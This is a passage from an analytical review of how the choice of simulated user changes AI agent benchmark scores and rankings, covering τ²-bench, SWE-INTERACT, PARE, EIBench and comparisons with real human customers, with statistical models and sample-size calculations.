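Barres and colleagues also ran a third condition, Oracle Plan, that varied what the agent knew. The agent received the full list of actions that would solve the task but still had to get the user to perform the user's share of them. Both agents did better than in the normal setting, and o4-mini improved more. Working out the solution was therefore part of the difficulty even with a user present. Either the agent or the user could have caused the remaining failures.

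### Easy, Hard and no persona

Barres and colleagues call the office administrator the Easy persona and the retired librarian the Hard one. Some telecom tasks had no persona, and agents did about as well on those as on the Hard tasks, or worse.

This is odd if one expects a model without a persona to act as a cooperative customer. The administrator's detailed feedback might be an advantage over the other two. The librarian, by contrast, may worry about losing her photos when the agent asks her to reboot the phone.

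Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test agents with well-defined personas. The advice may be good, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because each persona had different tasks. An even split would put 38 tasks in each group, few enough for a ten-point gap to arise by chance. Running every task with all three versions of the customer would remove this problem.

### Telecom scores since 2025

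In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of telecom tasks, compared with 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks. The best of the four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49% on telecom. In the summary for their ICML 2026 presentation, Barres and colleagues still give 34% to 49% as the range for "the best current assistants", but those figures are far out of date. On Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 lead with 99.1%.

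Some high scores may be inflated. Yano and colleagues found that the benchmark's software dropped episodes in which the agent repeatedly returned nothing, and that counting them as failures lowered Qwen3.5-4B's telecom score from 98.7 to 52.0. But after the same correction, GLM-5.2 still scored 98.2 and the largest Qwen3.5 model 98.5, so the progress among strong agents is real.

Given the new scores, both problems that Barres and colleagues measured in telecom must have shrunk to a couple of points at most for the strongest pairings. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time with a user can't do 18 points better without one, and it couldn't reach 98% if the user made critical errors in 6% of conversations.

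### When the user causes most of the failures

Early endings are still a problem in the shop tasks. Yano and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the user model for their Japanese benchmark and had GPT-5.6 Sol decide whether the agent, the simulated user or the benchmark had caused each failure. They then repeated the shop tasks with the simulated user's general guidelines in English, but kept the conversations in Japanese. The table gives the number of episodes out of 342.

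| Agent | User guidelines | Passed | Agent's fault | User's fault | Benchmark's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | English | 305 | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Japanese | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | English | 299 | 23 | 8 | 12 |

With Japanese guidelines, the simulated user caused more than half of GLM-5.2's failures. In most of the user's failures, it ended the conversation before the task was complete, and only the guidelines explain when to end it. When the guidelines were in English, the number of these failures fell by half or more for both agents.

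The ranking of the two agents also reversed. Qwen3.5-397B passed 12 more episodes than GLM-5.2 with the Japanese guidelines and 6 fewer with the English ones. Differences of this size could be chance, but GLM-5.2 had failed more episodes because of the user's mistakes with the Japanese guidelines, so it had more to gain. It isn't clear why the same user model ended conversations early more often with GLM-5.2 than with Qwen3.5-397B.

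Some user models make critical errors much more often than others. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, Yano and colleagues found critical user errors in 24% of episodes when GLM-5.2 also played the user, and in about 50% when either of two Qwen models did. They count an error as critical if it affects the evaluation result, which could include letting an agent pass when it shouldn't. That might be why the 24% is more than double the GLM-5.2 pair's failure rate of about 10% in the finished benchmark.

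Real users cause failures too. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a τ²-bench agent succeeded in 61% of episodes with people. Excluding failures that a model attributed to the user or the environment raised this to 75%, so such failures made up about 19% of all episodes with people. With UserLM, a small model trained to write as users do, the same exclusion raised the agent's success rate from 22% to 70%, so the unadjusted score would greatly understate the agent's ability.

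### A user who approves payments

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong et al., 2026) gives the simulated user even more to do. Its 50 long tasks are based on the work of a payments company, and the simulated user plays a business customer who submits documents and approves transactions. The reference solutions average 28.6 tool calls by the user. Each approval covers one request on its current terms, so the agent has to ask again if the terms change.

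Zhao and colleagues checked whether the simulated user performed one operation at a time and reported the result before doing anything else. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as both agent and user, the simulated user broke this protocol on 4 of the 50 tasks. It approved several things at once in two of them and kept using its tools without reporting back in the other two. Zhao and colleagues then clarified in the prompt when the user should return control to the agent, and found no violations on the same tasks.

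The revised prompt may well be better, but the evidence is weak. If the two prompts were equally good, four changes would all go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125. The check also covered only turn-taking, so a simulated user that approved the wrong payment would have passed as long as it replied at the right moment.

Changing the user model made little difference. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the success rate ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% across four user models. Each rate comes from 150 runs, so chance alone could produce a spread of that size. This user acts far more often than John Smith does, which suggests that the choice of user model doesn't always matter more when the user acts more. Perhaps the tasks are so hard that the agent usually fails for reasons unrelated to the user. The range was also narrow on UserProxyBench's banking tasks, which were hard for the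 agent with every user model.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the simulated user and put everything the customer knew in the opening request. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. They take this to mean that agents struggle to draw out a customer's requirements and keep track of them. That probably explains most of the increase, but removing the user also removed any mistakes the user would have made, as in τ²-bench's No-User condition.

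## How scores and rankings change when the simulated user is replaced

In *UserProxyBench*, GPT-5.5's mean reward varied by 15.2 points depending on the user model. On BizAgentBench's payment tasks, an agent's success rate varied by only about five points across four user models. Each comparison used a single agent, so neither shows whether replacing the simulated user would change which agent ranks first, which depends on whether the new user helps or hurts every agent equally.

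### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose an experimenter runs several agents with several simulated users on the same tasks. The score of agent a with simulated user u is then

R(a, u) = μ + α_a + β_u + γ_au + ε_au.

Here μ is the mean score over all pairings. The agent effect α_a is how far agent a's average lies above or below μ, and the user effect β_u is the same for simulated user u. The agent-user interaction effect γ_au is the part of the score specific to the pairing of a and u. The noise ε_au comes from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs.

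If agents a and b face the same simulated user, the difference between their scores is

R(a, u) − R(b, u) = (α_a − α_b) + (γ_au − γ_bu) + (ε_au − ε_bu).

Both μ and β_u have cancelled, so a level shift, such as an easier simulated user adding eight points to every agent's score, doesn't change the gap between agents. The interaction effects don't cancel. If agent a does four points better with this user than its average would suggest, and agent b does four points worse, the gap is eight points wider than its average across users.

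Two papers that used different simulated users, u and v, are in a worse position:

R(a, u) − R(b, v) = (α_a − α_b) + (β_u − β_v) + (γ_au − γ_bv) + (ε_au − ε_bv).

Now only μ cancels, so even a pure level shift can put the weaker agent ahead.

An interaction effect doesn't always change the ranking. For example, if a simulated user hangs up early in half of all conversations, two agents' success rates could fall from 80% and 40% to 40% and 20%. The agents stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20, which is an interaction in the additive model.

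### One agent with four user models

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the user model. They ran the full set three times with each user model.

| User model | Mean success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
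| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

Scores with the two Claude user models differ by 8.9 points. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is √((3.3² + 3.5²)/3), or about 2.8 points. The largest of six pairwise gaps can be big by chance, but under Tukey's test, which accounts for this, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is still below 5%. Scores with three of the four user models are within 4.3 points of one another, which chance could explain.

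Seshadri and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of newer models' greater capability from that of contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark's tasks during training. GPT-4o came out a month before τ-bench, and Sonnet 4.5 more than a year after it. A user model that had seen the tasks and their solutions might steer the agent towards the right outcome, for example by naming the exact product the solution requires, without being any better at playing a customer. Writing new tasks in the same style and checking whether newer models keep their advantage would help settle this.

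Seshadri and colleagues also suggest that results may be more stable when the agent and the user are the same model, because the standard deviation was only 1.2 when GPT-4o played both roles. Three runs are too few to support this. Even if two user models were equally variable, their standard deviations over three runs would differ by as large a factor as those of GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 almost a quarter of the time.

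Because GPT-4o is the only agent in the table, the results also don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 is an easier simulated user for every agent (a level shift) or suits GPT-4o in particular (an interaction effect).

Changing the prompt also changes the simulated user, even if the model stays the same. On a subset of 18 tasks, Seshadri and colleagues told the GPT-4o user to say "please" and "thank you" sparingly, and the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three episodes out of 90. They put more emphasis on the 11 tasks that changed difficulty level, meaning the number of successes in five runs. But a rerun with the same prompt would also have changed the level of many tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, two sets of five runs will have different numbers of successes about three-quarters of the time.

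### Two user models for coding agents

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 programming tasks from three existing benchmarks and hides most of the requirements from the agent. The simulated user opens with a short, vague request. It then inspects the agent's plan and code with commands that search and read files, and adds requirements one at a time. It imitates the most common kind of user in a collection of real coding sessions, a terse senior developer who is fussy about exact interfaces. The original benchmarks' tests and rubrics determine whether the final code passes, so the simulated user affects the result only through the conversation.

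When given all the requirements at the start, Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT 5.5 solved 48.0%. With a simulated user, they averaged 26.7% and 24.7%.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent once with Opus 4.7 as the simulated user and once with GPT 5.5. GPT 5.5 followed the persona more closely and criticised the code in more detail. It also spread the requirements over more turns, while Opus 4.7 tended to give several at once. With Opus 4.8 as the agent, switching the user from Opus 4.7 to GPT 5.5 raised the average number of exchanges from 6.9 to 11.8, and the user's own commands from 19 to 90.

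The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the effects calculated from those percentages.

| Agent | Opus 4.7 as user | GPT 5.5 as user | Agent effect | Interaction effect with GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | +6.3 | +3.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 25.3 | 24.0 | +4.2 | −1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7 | 20.0 | −3.1 | +1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
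| Mean | 19.5 | 21.4 | | |

The overall mean is 20.4. Agents average 21.4 with GPT 5.5 as the user, so its user effect is 21.4 − 20.4 = +1.0. Opus 4.8 averages 26.7 over the two users, so its agent effect is 26.7 − 20.4 = +6.3. Without any interaction, Opus 4.8 would have scored 20.4 + 6.3 + 1.0 = 27.7 with GPT 5.5. It scored 30.7, so the interaction effect is 30.7 − 27.7 = +3.0. With only two users, each agent's interaction effects are equal and opposite, so the effect for Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 as the user is −3.0.

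Raghavendra and colleagues argue that the more thorough user improved final performance because the agents had heard every requirement by the end. When GPT 5.5 classified the causes of 287 failed runs, about 12% of its labels were for a requirement the simulated user had never mentioned, so there was room for improvement. But the five agents together solved only seven more tasks with GPT 5.5 as the user than with Opus 4.7 (80 versus 73). Two agents did better with GPT 5.5, two did worse, and Kimi K2.6 solved 11 tasks with each.

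Kimi usually submitted its work after the user's first correction. Replacing the simulated user has little effect on the score of an agent that barely talks to it, which is one way an interaction effect between agent and user can arise.

The two strongest agents swapped places when the simulated user changed. GPT 5.5 solved two more tasks than Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 as the user, and five fewer with GPT 5.5 as the user. The gap between them changed by 9.3 points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the four results are independent. Using the same tasks throughout should make the standard error somewhat smaller, but the swap could still easily be chance. Because each pairing was run only once, the last column of the table mixes the interaction between agent and user with noise.

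The persona mattered at least as much as the user model. Raghavendra and colleagues also gave Opus 4.7 a neutral prompt to state the requirements when the agent asked. The five agents then averaged 22.9%, compared with 19.5% with the fussy developer, and most needed about half as many exchanges. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 tied at 29.3%. A paper that names its user model but doesn't publish the prompt therefore omits information that may matter just as much.

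### Where rankings change

There is stronger evidence of interaction in customer service. For *Rufus-Air*, the developers of an open model ran four agents with three user models on τ²-bench, with four episodes per task. These are the retail results:

| User model | Rufus-Air (earlier version) | Nemotron-3-Super | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 57.0 |
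| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 80.7 |

GLM-4.5-Air trailed INTELLECT-3 by 11.4 points with Sonnet 4 as the simulated user and led it by 5.0 with Sonnet 5. Each agent-user pairing covers 456 episodes. If those are independent, the 16.4-point change is nearly four times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. The top agent also changed on the airline tasks, where Nemotron scored highest with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5 as the user, but Rufus-Air scored highest with Sonnet 4.5. In telecom, all four agents stayed in the same order, probably because most of their scores were much further apart, ranging from 32.7 to 95.4 with Sonnet 5 as the user.

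The effect of changing the simulated user also differs between domains. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised all four agents' retail scores by 5 to 18 points but lowered their telecom scores by 4 to 9 points. A correction for the user model estimated from retail tasks would therefore adjust telecom scores in the wrong direction.

A ranking is least likely to change when the score gaps between agents are larger than the score changes caused by replacing the simulated user. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing models, ranked six agents in the same order with each of three user models. The agents' averages spanned almost 29 points, while changing the user moved the overall mean by less than three points. The comparison included only user models that could run the benchmark's procedure reliably, which probably made the results more similar.

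Small differences between agents also sometimes persist when the user model changes. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained in three different ways ranked in the same order with all nine user models, although the best two methods were only 1.6 points apart on average. A comparison between conditions can also give the same result even when scores vary. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), the GPT-4.1 agent succeeded on 26.7% to 40.0% of tasks depending on the user model, but it did better with each of the four user models than when it worked alone.

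Replacing the whole simulator, both prompt and model, can also change how agents rank. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compared two simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' satisfaction. The Kendall correlations, which measure how consistently two rankings order pairs of agents, were 0.67 and 0.44. Assuming no ties, one simulator reversed about six of the 36 pairs and the other about ten, so the two simulators must have disagreed with each other on at least four pairs.

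### The order of assistants in PARE

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person using a phone. The agent watches the simulated user in apps such as email and the calendar, and offers help without being asked. For instance, it might offer to add a meeting that someone has just proposed by email. The simulated user accepts or rejects each offer, and the agent carries out the accepted ones. A program then checks whether the phone ends in the right state.

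Nathani and colleagues ran four agents with three user models on 50 scenarios, four times each. The table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the share of offers the user accepted.

| Agent | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5 (79.8) | 26.0 (49.5) | 36.5 (80.0) |
| GPT-5 | 37.0 (70.7) | 25.0 (34.7) | 36.5 (77.0) |
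| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 (68.0) | 26.0 (32.9) | 44.5 (74.6) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0 (61.6) | 13.5 (23.9) | 11.5 (76.4) |

Absolute success rates changed a great deal when the simulated user was replaced. Claude was the strictest user, accepting at most half of any agent's offers. This strictness lowered the Claude agent's success rate by almost 20 points compared with using GPT-5-mini as the user.

The agents' ranking by success rate changed with the model that simulated the user. The Claude agent led Gemini by 10.5 points with GPT-5-mini as the user, tied with it when Claude was the user, and trailed it by 8.0 points with Qwen. This 18.5-point change is more than four times its standard error. Only Qwen's last place was the same throughout. Nathani and colleagues conclude that the order of the agents held across all three user models, but this is nearly true only of acceptance rates, where Claude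 always came first and GPT-5 second.

Those standard errors cover only repeated runs of the same 50 scenarios. On the full set of 143, again with GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude and Gemini both scored 42%. Claude's 10.5-point lead on the smaller set therefore depends on the choice of scenarios.

### Do simulated users favour their own model?

If the same model plays both the agent and the user, the agent might have an advantage. It may find its own model's phrasing easier to understand, or the user may look kindly on replies that resemble its own. When a set of models all play both roles, a simple estimate of the advantage is

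λ = (mean score of same-model pairings) − (mean score of mixed pairings).

Each model appears equally often as agent and as user in both means, so the agent and user effects cancel in the difference between the means, leaving only interaction and noise.

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most visible case of favouritism. Their benchmark tests how well a model handles people's emotions, for example by comforting someone or refusing a request without making the person angrier. After each reply, the simulated user answers and updates two numbers that represent how upset it is and how much it trusts the agent. The final values determine the score, which runs from −100 to 100.

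Qwen3-Max scored 20.6 with itself as the user and 14.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek scored 23.3 with itself and 14.4 with Qwen. So

λ = (20.6 + 23.3)/2 − (14.8 + 14.4)/2 = 7.35.

Of the 15 agents, Qwen ranked third when Qwen simulated the user and 11th when DeepSeek did. DeepSeek ranked second with itself as the user and 10th with Qwen. People who compared the agents in pairs put these two in eighth and ninth place. When Zhu and colleagues left them out, the rankings from the two simulators had a correlation of 0.93.

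For 12 of the other 13 agents, scores with the two simulators differed by no more than 2.5 points. The exception, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 9.2 points higher with DeepSeek as the user, although neither simulator was a MiniMax model. One large difference could therefore have a cause other than self-pairing, but if self-pairing had no effect, it would be a coincidence for both self-paired agents to score much higher with themselves as the user. Using Qwen3-Max as the user did not clearly help the other Qwen agents, since two of the three scored higher with DeepSeek.

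Nathani and colleagues concluded that PARE showed no same-model bias because Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every user. But an agent can rank first with every user and still gain an advantage when the user is its own model. Claude's lead over GPT-5 in acceptance was 14.8 points with Claude as the user, 9.1 with GPT-5-mini and 3.0 with Qwen. Claude and Qwen were each tested as both agent and user, and for this pair λ is +11.0 for acceptance and −6.3 for success. The positive figure is hard to interpret because the Qwen user accepted about three quarters of every agent's offers, and a weak agent of any model will do relatively well with such an undemanding user.

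*Claw-Eval* (2026) crossed three models as agents and simulated users on 38 tasks in which the user consults the agent about subjects such as mortgages or statistics. The model that played the user also judged the answers, so replacing the user also replaced the judge. An agent passed a task only if it succeeded in all three runs.

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT 5.4 as agent |
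|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Claude came first in all three settings, and its lead was no larger when Claude was the user and judge. GPT 5.4 seems to have benefited from having its own model in those roles. When it replaced Claude as user and judge, its score as an agent fell by 13.1 points, while the other two agents lost 25.0 on average, and it moved from third place to second. By the same comparison, Gemini was slightly worse off with its own model, but that comparison treats the Claude setting as neutral. Measured against all three settings, Gemini's interaction effect with itself is +2.3 points, which is less than the 2.6 points one task is worth.

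SWE-INTERACT allows a similar estimate for model families. It tested GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 as agents, with GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 as simulated users. Both agents did better when the simulated user came from the other family.

| Source | What decides the result | Same-model minus mixed pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The simulated user | +7.4 |
| Nathani and colleagues, acceptance | The simulated user | +11.0 |
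| *Claw-Eval* | Largely a judge of the same model as the user | +3.1 |
| Nathani and colleagues, success | A program that checks the phone | −6.3 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues (same family) | The original tests and rubrics | −4.7 |

The difference is positive wherever the user model also acts as the judge, and negative in the other two cases. Five small comparisons can't establish a rule, and the last difference is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points. But the pattern fits research on models as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate their own output, and that Claude and GPT judges also favour other models in their family. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own output. The favouritism in EIBench may therefore come mostly or entirely from how the simulated user scores the conversation,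 rather than from how it talks.

τ-bench and its successors mostly compare databases or phone states, which leaves less room for this kind of bias. A simulated user could still behave more helpfully towards its own model, but Yano and colleagues found no sign of it in their Japanese version. GLM-5.2 made no fewer errors as the user when the agent was also GLM-5.2.

### An experiment that could separate the effects

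The best design would run every agent with every user model on the same tasks, several times each. AgentClinic, a medical benchmark, has crossed models in the roles of doctor and patient in this way. Repeated runs can distinguish an interaction between agent and user model from noise, which SWE-INTERACT's single runs can't. A test for same-model advantage would need several models to play both roles, and a program or a judge unrelated to any of them to score the results. Replacing the user and the judge separately would then show which was biased.

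The number of tasks this takes depends on two kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between runs of the same task. In an agent benchmark, it includes variation from both the agent and the simulated user. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks.

Giving both agents the same tasks removes much of the data noise. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the analyst can take the difference between their scores on each question, so differences in difficulty between questions no longer matter. The more closely the two models' results are correlated, the more this helps.

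Let v be the variance between runs of one task, ω² the variance between tasks in the true difference between the two agents, and K the number of runs per task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ with the usual 5% test, one needs about

n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2v/K) / δ²

tasks. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

As an illustration, take two agents that succeed about 70% of the time. A single result then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.10 of this is variation between runs and 0.11 is variation between tasks, and the two agents' true success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Then ω² = 2 × 0.11 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.044. Detecting a difference of five points (δ = 0.05) would take roughly these numbers of tasks:

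| Runs per task | Both agents on the same tasks | Each agent on its own set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 1,320 |
| 4 | 300 | 850 |
| 10 | 200 | 750 |

τ²-bench has 114 retail tasks. Under these assumptions, a single run of each could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points, and four runs about 8. No number of runs would get it down to five points if the result is meant to hold for new tasks of the same kind. Someone who cares only about those 114 tasks can drop ω² from the formula, and then six runs are enough. Bjarnason and colleagues likewise recommend several runs per task, and a calculation of this kind before the experiment to decide how many.

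An interaction effect is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting a five-point change in the gap between two agents when the user model changes would take roughly 1,260 to 1,530 tasks if each pairing of agent and user model runs each task once, or 310 to 590 if each pairing runs each task four times. The lower figure in each range applies if the agents' relative strengths on each task are the same with both user models.

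Adding tasks doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of user model, though. Across the retail pairings in *Rufus-Air*, the interaction effects have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points after subtracting an estimate of the noise. If that is typical, the gap between two agents measured with one user model varies around its average over many user models with a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. Averaging over four user models would halve that standard deviation. All three users in that experiment were Claude Sonnets, so the variation across model families may well be larger.

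## Simulated customers compared with real people

An agent's score changes when one user model replaces another, but this doesn't show which score is closest to the one the agent would get with real people. Measuring that requires having people play the customer while the agent and the tasks stay the same. Two teams did this with τ-bench in 2026.

### 165 tasks with people as customers

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each participant read a task's private instruction, played that customer in a web chat with a GPT-5.2 agent, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations, so the researchers could compare people with each other as well as with the 31 simulated users.

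People wrote much less neatly than GPT-4o did. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| had fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| contained a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| switched to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

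In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and zip code. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence, added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order ID, and later thanked the agent for handling everything. In an airline task, the agent looked at the wrong reservation. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

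Seshadri and colleagues also compared a GPT-4o simulated user with people, both talking to a GPT-4o agent, and found a similar difference in politeness. The simulated user was polite in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked a question in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Its turns averaged 13.4 words, which is within the range of averages for different groups of participants (11.2 to 14.8). The finding that simulated users are too polite therefore looks more solid than the finding that their turns are too long. People may mix two-word replies with longer ones, which would leave their average about the same as the simulated user's.

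### The Dice score and the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measure human-likeness with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a behaviour has rate M for the simulated user and H for people, the score is

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For short turns, this is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7. Identical rates score 100.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A simulated user that does something twice or half as often as people scores 66.7, whether the behaviour is common or rare. The score also compares averages, so a crowd of moderately polite customers can get the same score as a mixture of very polite and very rude ones.

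The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers. Four are average Dice scores for communication style, the information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth is 100 minus the outcome calibration error, which measures how far, in percentage points, the agent's success with simulated users differs from its success with people. The sixth is how closely the model's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversation.

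DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulated users:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups of participants with each other, which gave people a score of 92.7. DeepSeek did worst on communication style, scoring 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people.

These scores depend on more than the user model. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same human conversations, but ran it on τ²-bench with a Gemma 4 31B agent. DeepSeek's four behavioural scores averaged 57.1, compared with about 73 in the original study. The score for reactions to errors fell the most, from 87.6 to 54.4, perhaps because a different agent makes different errors. In a blind test for the same paper, 16 annotators judged the customer to be human 80.0% of the time when it was a person and 46.5% of the time when it was DeepSeek.

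### Stronger models are not reliably better customers

Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models were reliably more like people only in the GPT series comes from plotting the index against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Here are some of the index scores, in rough order of release:

| GPT | Index | Claude | Index | Gemini | Index |
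|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | Claude 3 Haiku | 61.8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 |

Even the GPT trend comes mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, since the other five GPT models all scored between 71.2 and 73.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely because it reacted to errors and asked for clarification more like people do. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored higher than any Claude model. Three of the four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored below 63.

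*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) asked a judge model to tell real users' replies from imitations. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were not much better at passing for the user than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared twelve models and found that their ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated itself about as often as real users did, but its style was only moderately similar to theirs. GPT-5.2 repeated itself far more.

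The models Zhou and colleagues tested are all old now, and newer ones may have a different fault. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had each model write the user's next message. A judge model then classified whether the message pushed back, for example by disputing what the assistant had said.

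| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five models pushed back more than people did. The exception, Haiku 4.5, is the oldest of the three Claude models. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations.

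Part of the reason seems to be that the models have more knowledge than the people they simulate. After a challenge, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time when the assistant was right and 48.8% when it was wrong, compared with 19.3% and 23.8% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

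This failure differs from the one Zhou and colleagues describe, in which the simulated customer goes along with an agent's mistakes. The settings also differ, since Huang's simulated users had no task to complete. The judge missed about half of the disagreements in a separate set of labelled conversations, so the true rates may be higher. But the results are a reason not to assume that every simulated user is too agreeable. An agent would also not have to notice a character's mistakes if the model playing that character corrected them.

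### Success rates and outcome calibration error

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and the highest rate was 77.8%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that 14.2-point difference is about 3 points, so picking the highest of 31 results can't explain the difference.

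Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated users who volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and never get annoyed. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing those behaviours one at a time. The agent did worse with all four specialised models than with people, which they attribute to poor role adherence. This explanation is also plausible but untested.

An average can hide errors that cancel. If a simulated user makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard, the agent's overall success rate may still come out right. Both teams therefore adapted a measure from machine learning called expected calibration error. They sort the tasks into groups of similar difficulty, called bins, and compute

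E = Σ w_b × |s_sim(b) − s_human(b)|.

The outcome calibration error is the weighted average of the absolute difference between s_sim(b) and s_human(b), the agent's success rates in bin b with simulated users and with people. The weight w_b is the bin's share of the data. Taking the absolute value stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

Zhou and colleagues also found a calibration error between groups of human participants, of 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, and GPT-4o's was slightly larger, at 9.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest, at 33.9.

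Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest scores on the User-Sim Index, so behaving like people is evidently different from predicting their results. Across the 31 simulated users, the correlation between the average of the four behavioural scores and the calibration error is only about −0.15, and it is close to zero without the four specialised models. How human a simulated user sounds is therefore not a good basis for choosing one to predict how often an agent will succeed with people.

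### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and chose three from each group. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. Nearly every participant group, defined by age and by dialect or country, had about 40 people.

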